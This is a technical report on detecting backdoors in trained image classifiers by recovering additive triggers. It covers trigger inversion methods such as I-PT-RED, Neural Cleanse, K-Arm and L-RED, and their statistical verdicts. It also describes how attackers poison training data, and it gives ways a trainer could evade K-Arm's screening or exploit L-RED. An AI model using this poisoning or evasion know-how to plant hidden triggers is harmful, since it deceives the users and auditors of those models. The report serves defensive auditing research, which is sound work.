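# Recovering backdoor triggers from trained models by additive perturbation

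## Backdoor triggers and what an auditor has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular change, called the trigger, and then gives an output that an attacker chose beforehand. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In these models, the attacker's chosen output is a wrong label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical face recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears on or near the face.

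An auditor with the trained model can try to recover the trigger by searching for one small change that makes the model assign many clean inputs to the same wrong class. This is called trigger inversion, or reverse-engineering. In its additive form, the change is a vector $v$ that the auditor adds to every input $x$, or to the activations that $x$ produces inside the network.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

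Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They take images from one or more source classes, add the trigger, label them as the target class and get them into the training set. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, did this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added a faint pattern to 1,000 pictures of automobiles, labelled the results "truck" and mixed them with the 50,000 clean training images, a poisoning rate of just under 2%. Across 25 classifiers trained on such data, the attack success rate, meaning the share of test automobiles with the pattern that were classified as trucks, averaged 97.4%. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network and no control over its training, and developers who gather data from many sources may well include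 some from an attacker.

So few examples suffice because they all have the trigger in common, whereas the honest features of a class vary from picture to picture with species, angle and light. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, illustrate the effect with a linear classifier, which gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that training leaves every training example on the right side by a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean source image $x$, and for the same image with the trigger $v$ and the target label $t$, this means

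$$w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad w_t \cdot (x+v) - w_s \cdot (x+v) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves $w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger alone must favour the target class by at least twice the margin, because it has to cancel the true class's lead and then give the target class an equal one. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an intuition, but it is consistent with how reliably a small amount of poisoned data works.

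An auditor can learn almost nothing about a backdoor from a model's accuracy on clean test data. The test images lack the trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor, and the only possible trace is a slight loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poisoned classifiers scored 91.2% on clean images and the unpoisoned ones 91.5%, a gap no wider than the standard deviation between training runs. Among the four models that Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves, the largest loss was 2.62 percentage points, in a system for recognising 65 faces. A customer who received that model would see 95.7% accuracy and, without a clean version for comparison, would not know that 98.3% was possible.

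A one-to-one attack has a single source class, as with the automobiles, while an all-to-one attack uses every class except the target as a source. Some attackers edit a model's weights after training. Others use "clean-label" attacks, which poison only images that already belong to the target class, so that no label looks wrong.

### Ways of putting a trigger into an image

The operation that puts a trigger into an input is the incorporation mechanism. The additive one is

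$$x' = [x + v]_c,$$

where $x$ is the array of pixel values, $v$ is an array of the same shape, and $[\cdot]_c$ clips each value to its permitted range, here 0 to 1. Patch replacement overwrites part of the picture instead. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, a patch $u$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot u.$$

Blending lets the original show through, by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

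$$x' = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot u.$$

A multiplicative trigger scales the pixel values, $x' = [x \odot u]_c$. Xiang and colleagues tried one that multiplied the chosen pixels by 1.02 and left the others unchanged. A warping trigger bends the image very slightly, so that its contents shift a little, and has no pattern that one could add or paste.

The mechanisms differ in the change $x'-x$ that they make to a picture. For an additive trigger, the change is $v$ for every picture, except where clipping reduces it. For a patch, it is $m\odot(u-x)$, which depends on the picture underneath. Multiplicative triggers and warps also make changes that depend on the picture. A search for one shared pixel-level vector therefore fits the additive mechanism exactly and the others only loosely, if at all. An auditor cannot run a separate search for every mechanism, because an attacker who can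 alter digital images freely has an uncountable number of operations to choose from, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

The chessboard pattern behind the automobile figures above shows how faint a working trigger can be. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The chessboard raises every second pixel in all three colours, so 1,536 numbers go up by roughly the same amount $a$. The L2 norm of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares, is then $a\sqrt{1536}$, or about $39.2a$. A norm of 0.2 was enough for the attack, which makes $a$ about 0.005. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, that is little more than one level, which people can't see even when they look for it.

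The same researchers also used a trigger that alters one colour value in each of four pixels. Its L2 norm is 0.6, so each value changes by about 0.3, close to a third of the full range, which a careful viewer can spot. This trigger is larger than the chessboard by the L2 norm but much smaller by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes and gives about 1.2 against nearly 8. Whether a perturbation counts as small therefore depends partly on the norm the defender picks.

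Some triggers are large and plainly visible but look innocent, such as a pair of glasses on a face or a bird in the sky. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) treats these as a separate category from imperceptible triggers, which are usually additive and have a bounded norm. The additive search was built to find imperceptible triggers.

### The post-training setting

Most people who need such a search get the model after it has been trained. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, mention a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see its data, and a small company that fine-tunes someone else's foundation model for its own customers. Others outsource training or run an old system whose training data is lost. In this report, "the auditor" means anyone in these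 positions.

The auditor has the trained network, with full access to its weights, and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples from every class. These examples need not come from the developer; if the developer trained on one database of dog breeds, for example, the auditor can use another. Xiang and colleagues mainly used 100 images per class, and Li and colleagues used ten. Sets of this size are far too small to train a good network from scratch. This restriction matters because an auditor with enough clean data and computing power could remove the backdoor by retraining, without finding it.

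The auditor does not have the training set, so cannot search it for poisoned examples and must look for traces of the attack in the model's weights. The auditor also has no clean model for the same task, which could replace the suspect model or at least help calibrate a detector. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, did let detectors learn from sample networks labelled as backdoored or clean, but Xiang and colleagues consider that help unrealistic in practice. The auditor does not even know whether an attack took place, and has to rely on a few assumptions about the attacker. The basic additive method makes strong assumptions, namely that the attack has a single target class and that the trigger is added to the input and is imperceptible to people.

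An auditor wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, which classes it involves, and what the trigger is. A method can answer some of these questions but not others. For instance, the detector in *MM-BD* looks for a class whose score can exceed all others by an abnormal margin, which identifies a target class but not the trigger. Source classes are harder to identify than the target class because a trigger planted using only automobile images often also causes the model to misclassify images from similar classes as the target. The attacker did not intend this effect, which is called collateral damage. Even a pattern that activates the backdoor may differ from the trigger the attacker used.

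### Why a small shared perturbation is suspicious

The idea behind the search comes from research on unpoisoned models. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is a small change computed for one image to make a classifier mislabel it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single small vector could do the same for most images. They sought a $v$ with norm at most $\xi$ such that the classifier's label for $x+v$ differs from its label for $x$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever adding the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would move the perturbed image across a decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the permitted norm.

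The method worked on all six networks tested, each trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Vectors with about 4% of the norm of a typical image changed the network's label for 78% to 94% of the images in a validation set that was not used to compute the vectors.

A small shared perturbation may still help reveal a backdoor, even though clean networks evidently have such perturbations too. A universal perturbation only has to give an image any wrong label, whereas a backdoor sends images to one particular class. Xiang and colleagues draw on the earlier work's observation that moving every image of class $s$ into class $t$ with the same vector requires a far larger vector than moving one such image. They assume that $d(s,t)$, the norm of the smallest perturbation that moves a large share of class $s$ (say 80%) into class $t$, is large for an ordinary pair of classes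 and can be much smaller for a backdoored pair.

*L-RED* (2020), a later paper on a faster version of the search, states the premise that a backdoored pair needs only a small perturbation while ordinary pairs need a large one. The claim about the backdoored pair is close to a matter of logic. The attacker's own trigger $v^*$ moves most source images to the target, so the smallest perturbation that does so cannot be larger than $v^*$. The claim about ordinary pairs is an empirical regularity with exceptions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their fooled images gathered in a few "dominant labels", which suggests that some classes in a clean network are unusually easy to push images into. Li and colleagues call universal perturbations a kind of "natural" or "intrinsic" backdoor, and *MM-BD* describes ruling out intrinsic backdoors as an open problem. A perturbation's norm therefore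 cannot prove an attack by itself, and the auditor has to compare pairs within the same network and look for one that stands out.

In one test on CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues deliberately gave the chessboard trigger a norm of 1.2, six times what the attack needed. Ordinary pairs in the 25 classifiers tested required perturbations with an average norm of 1.24, only slightly larger than the planted trigger. For the backdoored pair, the search found fainter chessboards that worked, with an average norm of 0.10. A network can respond to a much weaker version of the trigger it was trained on, so the trigger's size is only an upper bound on the perturbation needed.

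### From Neural Cleanse to I-PT-RED

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, was one of the first methods to build a detector on this comparison. Wang and colleagues picture a backdoor as a shortcut from the regions of the other classes into the target's region. Their method treats each class $t$ in turn as the possible target and looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

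over clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the network's prediction and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the prediction approaches $t$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the mask small. Mask values range continuously from 0 to 1, which lets gradient methods adjust them. A model with $K$ classes calls for $K$ searches, and a class whose mask comes out abnormally small is the suspect.

In this basic form, the method assumes that the trigger covers little of the image and works on every class except the target. The CIFAR-10 automobile attack described above violates both assumptions, because its chessboard pattern changes half of all pixels and it has only one source class. The method of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, which appeared as a preprint in August 2019 and in a journal in 2022, does not use a mask. For each pair of source and target classes, it searches for the smallest additive vector,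 which can have any shape and be anywhere in the image.

The 2020 revision of the preprint calls the method AD, for anomaly detection, while *MM-BD* and Yang and colleagues call it PT-RED. The textbook *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* (2023) spells out the longer name, I-PT-RED, as "imperceptible-backdoor post-training reverse-engineering defense". For ten classes, the method runs 90 searches, each over the clean images of a single source class, while Neural Cleanse runs ten.

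## Finding the smallest perturbation shared by a class

Each of those 90 searches concerns one ordered pair of classes, a possible source $s$ and a possible target $t$. The order matters, because a backdoor that turns automobiles into trucks does not in general turn trucks into automobiles. Xiang and colleagues state the problem for a single pair as

$$\min_v\; d(v) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf{1}\big(f([x+v]_c)=t\big)\;\ge\;\pi .$$

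Here $D_s$ is the auditor's set of clean images from class $s$, and $f$ gives the network's predicted class. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its argument is true and 0 otherwise, so the left side of the constraint is the share of images that $v$ moves into class $t$. The auditor chooses $\pi$, the minimum share required, and $d$, the measure of size, usually the L2 norm.

### From a count to a gradient

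Even for a small colour image, $v$ has far too many entries to try every combination. The usual alternative is gradient descent, which calculates how the objective changes with each entry and adjusts all of them slightly to improve it. This does not work when the objective is a count of misclassified images, because the count's derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the auditor brightens one pixel very slightly, almost certainly no image crosses a decision boundary, so the count stays the same. At the rare points where an image does cross, the count jumps and has no derivative.

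Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the count with the network's confidence. The last layer of a classifier usually turns its scores into posterior probabilities $p(c\mid x)$, one for each class, which add up to 1. The surrogate objective is the mean probability of the target class, with a minus sign so that descending raises it:

$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} p\big(t \mid [x+v]_c\big).$$

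This quantity changes smoothly with $v$, so its gradient shows which pixel changes would bring the images closer to class $t$, even while the network still classifies every image correctly. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only $v$ changes.

The algorithm is short:

1. Set $v$ to zero and compute $\rho$, the share of clean images from $s$ that the network already classifies as $t$.
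2. If $\rho$ is at least $\pi$, stop and keep $v$.
3. Otherwise, take a step against the gradient, $v \leftarrow v - \delta\,\nabla J_{st}(v)$, where $\delta$ is the step size.
4. Compute $\rho$ again for the new $v$ and go back to step 2.

The count is still the stopping rule. $J_{st}$ does not include the size of $v$, although the aim is to make $v$ small. To keep it small, the method relies on starting at zero and stopping as soon as the vector works. Adding a penalty on size could produce a smaller vector, but the auditor would then have to choose the penalty's weight, probably by another search. Xiang and colleagues found that the version without a penalty already gives much smaller vectors for backdoored pairs than for other pairs, which is all the later comparison requires. The size of each vector found is an upper bound on the true minimum for its pair.

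### A worked example with three features

In a linear classifier with two classes and three input features, let $w$ be the target's weight vector minus the source's. Adding $v$ to an image raises the target's score, relative to the source's, by $w\cdot v$. Suppose the auditor has five source images, on which the source class leads by margins of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. With $\pi = 0.8$, four of the five must change class, so $w\cdot v$ must exceed 5, but the image with a margin of 9 can remain in the source class.

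For a given length of $v$, $w\cdot v$ is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $w$, where it equals $\lVert w\rVert\lVert v\rVert$. The smallest vector that works therefore has norm $5/\lVert w\rVert$. In a clean network with $w=(3,4,0)$, the third feature doesn't help distinguish the classes. Suppose poisoning gives that feature a weight of 12 and the attacker's trigger is $(0,0,0.5)$. The trigger shifts the score by $12\times0.5=6$, enough to move four of the five images.

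| | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference $w$ | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 12) |
| Norm of $w$ | 5 | 13 |
| Smallest working $v$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.089, 0.118, 0.355) |
| Norm of $v$ | 1.0 | 5/13 ≈ 0.385 |

The backdoor cuts the required norm by a factor of 2.6, which is the kind of gap the auditor hopes to see. The gradient algorithm would find both vectors, because in a two-class linear model every gradient of $J_{st}$ is a multiple of $w$, so small steps from zero move straight along $w$. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as $v$ grows, so the path is not guaranteed to be the shortest.

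The vector recovered from the backdoored network has norm 0.385, while the attacker's trigger had norm 0.5. Part of the difference is because the trigger was larger than necessary, since $(0,0,0.417)$ would also have shifted the score by 5. The rest comes from the first two features, which are unrelated to the trigger but also favour the target class. Using them a little reduces the norm from 0.417 to 0.385. These two features supply 25/169 of the shift in score, or about 15%, and the cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the trigger is $12/13$, or about 0.92.

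The search returns the smallest perturbation that works, which is generally a mixture of the trigger and the target class's ordinary features. Yang and colleagues explain why with a more general linear model. In some linear classifiers, such as support vector machines, the weight vector of a class is a sum of its training examples with non-negative coefficients. For a backdoor's target class, the sum includes both poisoned and clean examples, so a perturbation can raise the class's score using features of both. Their later method adds a penalty that steers the search away from the features of the clean examples.

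The auditor recovers more of the trigger when the network has learned it more strongly. If poisoning had put a weight of only 5 on the third feature, $w$ would be $(3,4,5)$, with norm 7.07. The smallest working vector would then have norm 0.71, not far below the clean network's 1.0, and its cosine with the trigger's direction would also be 0.71. A small trigger weight thus makes the backdoor harder both to notice and to recover.

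### Choices in the search

If the step size $\delta$ is too small, the search takes very long, and if it is too large, the vector overshoots, ending with a share well above $\pi$ and a norm well above what the pair required. In the example, with steps of length 0.3, the vector would reach a norm of 1.2 in four steps for the clean network and 0.6 in two for the backdoored network, so the ratio between the norms would drop from 2.6 to 2. Overshooting matters most when the required vector is small, as it would be with a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues suggest choosing $\delta$ by line search, which tries several step lengths along the gradient.

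They set $\pi$ to 0.8. A much lower value makes the task too easy for ordinary pairs, because a vector that has to move only a few images starts to resemble an ordinary adversarial perturbation. With a value of 1, a single image that is hard to move can determine the result. In the example, the vector would have to overcome the margin of 9, and its norm in the backdoored network would be 0.69, larger than the attacker's trigger. The smallest perturbation is therefore guaranteed to be no larger than the trigger only if $\pi$ is no higher than the attack's success rate on the auditor's images. The choice matters little between these extremes. When Xiang and colleagues varied $\pi$ from 0.4 to 0.9 on the 25 classifiers with the four-pixel trigger, detection improved somewhat as $\pi$ rose but never fell below 80%.

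Some targets may be unreachable, especially when $\pi$ is close to 1, so the algorithm also needs a cap on the size of $v$, at which it stops. The pairwise search never reached the cap in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Neural Cleanse, which has to move images from nine classes at once, sometimes failed to reach 80% for a target class, and Xiang and colleagues discarded those results so that they would not distort its detection result.

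The auditor uses the norm only to measure the finished vector. A sparse trigger looks smaller by the L1 norm, as the four-pixel trigger did compared with the chessboard, so this norm helps distinguish it from the more diffuse vectors expected for ordinary pairs. Xiang and colleagues correctly identified the attack in all 25 four-pixel classifiers with the L1 norm and in 23 with the L2 norm. The choice made no difference for the chessboard. They express no strong preference and use L2 by default.

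They also tried two variants of $J_{st}$. In $J_{st}$, an image continues to influence the gradient after it has changed class, which wastes effort. The first variant avoids this by averaging the target's probability only over images that the network does not yet classify as $t$, much as the perceptron algorithm updates only on misclassified examples. The second leaves out source images that the network misclassified before any perturbation, because a careful attacker might have left them out when preparing the poison. Detection rates under the three objectives differed by at most one classifier in 25. The auditor needs only a wide gap between backdoored and ordinary pairs, which all three objectives produce.

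Yang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(t\mid x+v)$, for the same search, which weights the images differently. In the two-class example, an image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$ under the mean posterior and to $1-p$ under cross-entropy, where $p$ is the image's current probability of belonging to the target class. At the start, the image with a margin of 2 has $p\approx0.12$ and the one with a margin of 9 has $p\approx0.0001$. The first image therefore contributes about 850 times as much as the second under the mean posterior, but almost the same amount under cross-entropy. The mean posterior suits a goal of 80% because the search can in effect ignore the hardest images. However, its gradient nearly vanishes if the network gives the target class almost no probability on every image, a problem that cross-entropy avoids.

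### Why the search needs a group of images

The gap between backdoored and ordinary pairs appears only if the auditor has enough clean images. With a single image, the search just finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is small for almost any pair of classes. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) compares the smallest perturbation for each image with the smallest one that works for a group. Take two images from the same class and suppose that no smallest perturbation for either image works on the other. A vector that works on both must then be larger than either image's minimum, because any vector of exactly the minimum size that works on one image fails on the other. Each further image whose smallest perturbation points in a different direction can increase the required size again. A backdoor prevents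 this increase by giving all the source images a common direction in which a small perturbation is enough.

The linear example cannot show this effect because the smallest perturbation that moves an image out of its class lies along $w$ for every image, with or without a backdoor. The effect depends on the curved decision boundaries of deep networks, where the direction of this perturbation differs between images.

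In the CIFAR-10 tests with the four-pixel trigger, ten images per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the attacks, and the detection rate levelled off above about 25 images per class.

The same reasoning yields a different search for classifiers with only two classes, such as a test for a disease. Such a network has just two ordered pairs, so the auditor has almost nothing to compare a perturbation's size with. The 2022 paper has the auditor compute a separate minimal perturbation for every clean image and then check what fraction of the other images from that class it also moves. The average of these fractions, which the paper calls expected transferability, satisfies

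$$\mathrm{ET} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}),$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that two random images' perturbations each work on the other image, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the chance that both fail. In a clean network, failure in both directions is the common case, and ET stays at or below one half. If the other class is a backdoor's target, the trigger tends to appear in everyone's solution and ET rises above one half. The auditor can therefore judge each class on its own. The theory doesn't guarantee the threshold for every clean network, because it rests on the observation that minimal perturbations seldom transfer.

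### What the search costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. With $N$ clean images per class, $T$ iterations per search and $K$ classes, Xiang and colleagues count $2N$ backpropagations in each iteration and hence

$$2NTK(K-1)$$

for the whole audit. Ten classes and 100 images per class make 18,000 for every iteration of the 90 searches. Neural Cleanse has the same formula, because it runs only $K$ searches but uses $(K-1)N$ images in each. In practice its $T$ is larger, since moving nine classes to the target is harder than moving one. On the four-pixel classifiers, the pairwise method took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse 912, on the same type of machine.

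Those 698 seconds come to just under eight seconds per pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. A network with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs, and one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 999,000. At eight seconds each, the ImageNet audit would take about three months, even before accounting for images and networks much larger than those of CIFAR-10. The searches are independent, so an auditor with many processors can run them in parallel, but the total work stays the same.

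Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) encountered this growth in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* when they applied Neural Cleanse's mask-based search to single source classes. The search took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) for a typical model from rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition, while round 2 allowed ten minutes per model. On ImageNet, the search took two weeks for one model.

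Shen and colleagues found that running every search for a few steps and continuing only with the most promising often discards the right answer. In one backdoored model, the true target's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. Their method, K-Arm, is based on the problem of a gambler who has to decide, pull by pull, which of many slot machines to play. Every candidate gets two rounds of optimisation. After that, the program usually continues with the candidate whose mask is small or has been shrinking fast, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that it can still find a target whose mask shrinks slowly at first. On the same TrojAI rounds, the average time fell to 1,773 seconds.

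A check that requires no optimisation saves further time. Poisoned training images still show the source class, so the network may learn to associate that class's ordinary features with the target label. Shen and colleagues keep a source-target pair only if the target's score ranks in the top quarter of all classes on at least 90% of the clean source images. This reduced the average time from 1,773 to 138 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. The check uses only clean images, so it could also precede an additive search, though the TrojAI models in this comparison had polygon-shaped patches as triggers.

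An attacker who controls training can undermine the check by teaching the network to give the target class low scores on clean source images. In a test with ten CIFAR-10 models, this reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger version of the same training reduced it to 40%. But the models' ordinary accuracy also dropped, from 80% to 71% with the weaker training and to 66% with the stronger.

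The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. It adds that scanning is harder for networks that locate and label several objects in one picture, because the search must consider many candidate boxes as well as pairs of classes. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A scanner that repeatedly narrows down the boxes reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

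### L-RED and the pooling of source classes

The auditor could also use fewer images per class by pooling the clean images of all other classes and running one search per target class. With ten classes and two images per class, each search would have 18 images, compared with two in a pairwise search. But a backdoor may have only one source class. A vector that must also move the other eight classes to the target could be nearly as large as the vector for a clean target, which would make the backdoor hard to detect.

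*L-RED* addresses this by letting the search decide how much each class should count. Let $q_s(v)$ be the share of clean images from class $s$ that $v$ moves to the target $t$, and give each class a weight $a_s$. The problem becomes

$$\min_{v,\,a}\; \lVert v\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q=\sum_{s\neq t} a_s\,q_s(v)\ge\pi,\qquad \sum_{s\neq t}a_s=1,\quad a_s\ge 0 .$$

Solving this problem exactly would bring no benefit. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so the best solution would put all the weight on whichever class is easiest to move. That would be the same as the pairwise search, which needs many images. The benefit comes from the algorithm's intermediate steps, which keep many classes involved for as long as possible.

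The search starts with $v=0$ and equal weights, and then alternates between two updates. It first moves $v$ by a small fixed distance, $10^{-4}$ in the experiments, in the direction that most increases the weighted average of $\log p(t\mid x+v)$. It then chooses new weights that maximise

$$\sum_{s\neq t} a_s\,q_s(v)\;-\;\kappa\sum_{s\neq t} a_s\log a_s .$$

The second term, including its minus sign, is $\kappa$ times the entropy of the weights, which is greatest when all the weights are equal. This is the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines an objective with a constraint, and it gives the method its name. Setting its derivatives to zero, with the weights required to sum to 1, gives

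$$a_s=\frac{e^{\,q_s(v)/\kappa}}{\sum_{c\neq t}e^{\,q_c(v)/\kappa}} .$$

$\kappa$ acts as a temperature. When it is high, the weights are almost equal, and as it approaches zero, all the weight goes to the class with the largest $q_s$. The algorithm sets $\kappa=-\log Q$, so the temperature falls as the weighted share of moved images, $Q$, rises. If the shares $q_s$ of two classes differ by 0.5, the class with the larger share gets 1.24 times the weight of the other when $Q$ is 0.1, and 9.4 times when $Q$ is 0.8. The search stops once $Q$ reaches $\pi$, which is 0.9 here.

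Committing to a class early would be a mistake because a class unrelated to the backdoor can lead by chance in the first few steps. All later steps would then optimize for an ordinary pair, and the resulting vector would be large. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also tried adjusting $v$ and the weights together by gradient ascent, but the outcome depended too much on the step size. Small steps left the weights almost equal, and large ones gave too much weight to the wrong classes.

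L-RED was tested on 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, with chessboard-like or four-pixel triggers and one, three or nine source classes. With two clean images per class, it found 56 of the 60 attacks and raised a false alarm on one of ten clean models. The pairwise search found fewer than half of the attacks even with eight images per class. With eight images per class, the two methods took similar times, mostly eight to ten minutes, because pooling doesn't reduce the work for a given number of images. With two per class, L-RED took two to three minutes. On CIFAR-100, with one image per class, it finished in under three hours, while the pairwise search needed several days.

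The weights also give some indication of the source classes. In the ten models with a four-pixel trigger and one source, the true source received by far the most weight on average, followed by the two classes with the worst collateral damage. L-RED appears to benefit from that damage. If some $v$ moves all the images of the single source class but only 30% of those in each of the other eight, repeated weight updates converge to a weight of about 0.24 for the source and a $Q$ of about 0.47, so $v$ has to keep growing until it moves more images from other classes. An attacker could exploit this by adding the trigger to training images from the other classes and labelling them correctly, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger in those classes. None of the 60 attacks did this.

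## Turning perturbation sizes into a verdict

For a network with ten classes, the pairwise search gives the auditor 90 vectors. One of them is always the smallest, even in a clean network, so the auditor has to decide how small is suspicious. Xiang and colleagues compare the smallest vector with the others. Their null hypothesis is that nobody attacked the network, in which case all 90 sizes come from a single distribution. They reject this hypothesis if a vector that small would be very improbable under that distribution.

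### From 90 sizes to one probability

The calculation has four steps for a network with $K$ classes:

1. Replace the size of each vector with its reciprocal, $r_{st} = 1/d(v_{st})$.
2. Set aside the $K-1$ largest reciprocals, which is nine for ten classes.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the other $(K-1)^2$ reciprocals, here 81, on the condition that they all lie below the smallest one set aside.
4. Calculate the probability that the largest of $K(K-1)$ draws from this distribution would be at least as large as the largest reciprocal observed, $r_{\max}$.

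Perturbation sizes cannot fall below zero, so the small vectors of a backdoor would be crowded into a narrow range just above zero. Taking reciprocals turns them into large values, which have no upper limit. For the deliberately strong chessboard trigger described earlier, the average norms of 0.10 for the backdoored pair and 1.24 for ordinary pairs become reciprocals of about 10 and 0.8. Reciprocals also limit the effect of failed searches, because a search that stops at its size cap gives a value close to zero, far from the upper tail used to reach the verdict.

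The Gamma distribution suits this purpose because it covers only positive values and has a long right tail. Its density is

$$g(r) = \frac{r^{a-1}e^{-r/b}}{\Gamma(a)\,b^a},$$

where $a$ sets the shape, $b$ sets the scale and $\Gamma(a)$ makes the total probability 1. Other one-tailed distributions, such as the exponential, can take its place. The auditor sets aside $K-1$ reciprocals because the method assumes a single target class, and a backdoor with one target can involve at most $K-1$ pairs, one for each possible source.

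Let $G(r)$ be the fitted probability that a single reciprocal is no larger than $r$. If the reciprocals are independent, the probability that all of them are no larger than $r_{\max}$ is $G(r_{\max})$ multiplied by itself $K(K-1)$ times. The probability that at least one is larger is therefore

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}.$$

Statisticians call this an order-statistic p-value because it concerns the largest value in a sample rather than a typical one. Xiang and colleagues raise an alarm if $p$ is below a threshold $\theta$, normally 0.05. The pair that produced $r_{\max}$ is then the suspected source and target, and its vector is the estimated trigger.

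Suppose that $G(r_{\max}) = 0.999$ in a ten-class network. An ordinary pair would produce a reciprocal this large once in a thousand times, but the auditor has checked 90 pairs, so $p = 1 - 0.999^{90} = 0.086$ and the auditor does not report a backdoor. If $G(r_{\max})$ were 0.9999, $p$ would be 0.009 and the auditor would report one. In a network with 100 classes and 9,900 pairs, the same value of 0.9999 would give $p = 0.63$, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

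For ten classes, $p$ falls below 0.05 when $G(r_{\max})$ exceeds about 0.99943. An ordinary pair should produce a reciprocal this large about once in 1,750 times, but the auditor has fitted the Gamma distribution to only 81 values, so the verdict depends on the shape of its tail well beyond the data. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, which is an approximation because pairs with the same target class are all affected by how easy that class is to reach.

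### Keeping the suspects out of the null

The auditor doesn't know whether the nine reciprocals set aside come from a backdoor. If they do, they must not influence the fit. If they don't, they are simply the upper end of the ordinary distribution, and the auditor must not act as if that end were empty. The conditional fit allows for both possibilities. With $r_{\text{cut}}$ for the smallest reciprocal set aside, it chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximise

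$$\sum_{i=1}^{(K-1)^2} \log\frac{g(r_i)}{G(r_{\text{cut}})}.$$

Dividing by $G(r_{\text{cut}})$ rescales the part of the density below the cut so that its total probability is 1. The fit therefore uses only the shape of the data below the cut and assumes nothing about how many values lie above it. The fitted $a$ and $b$ then define the whole distribution, including its tail.

An exponential distribution, a Gamma with $a=1$, makes it easy to calculate what happens otherwise. Suppose a clean network's 90 reciprocals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The largest will typically be about 4.9, and the 81 smallest will average only 0.74. Now suppose a backdoored network has 81 ordinary reciprocals that average 1 and nine backdoored ones that each equal 10.

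| How the auditor fits the null | $p$ for the clean network | $p$ for the backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 values | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| The 81 smallest, without the condition | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| The 81 smallest, with the condition | 0.49 | 0.004 |

Fitting all 90 values hides the attack, because the nine large reciprocals raise the fitted mean to 1.9 and then no longer stand out. Leaving those nine out without the condition reveals the attack but makes the fitted tail too short, so a threshold of 0.05 would give false alarms on about 29% of clean networks instead of 5%.

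Xiang and colleagues tried the fit to all 90 values on three groups of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. It detected 48%, 44% and 52% of the attacks, whereas the conditional fit detected 92%, 92% and 100%. Neither fit raised a false alarm on clean classifiers.

### Correcting for classes the network already confuses

Some pairs need only a small perturbation because the network often confuses the two classes already. If it labels 20% of clean cat pictures as dogs, the search has to move only another 60% of them to reach its target of 80%. The resulting vector could be small enough to raise an alarm even if there is no backdoor. Xiang and colleagues therefore estimate how large a perturbation would produce the existing confusion and add that to the size of the vector.

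The search itself provides the necessary data. At each iteration $\tau$ it has a vector of size $d_\tau$ that moves a share $\rho_\tau$ of the images to the target. The auditor fits a polynomial of order $M$ to these points, together with a horizontal shift $d_0$:

$$\min_{d_0,\,a_1,\dots,a_M}\;\sum_{\tau}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\,(d_\tau+d_0)^m-\rho_\tau\right]^2 .$$

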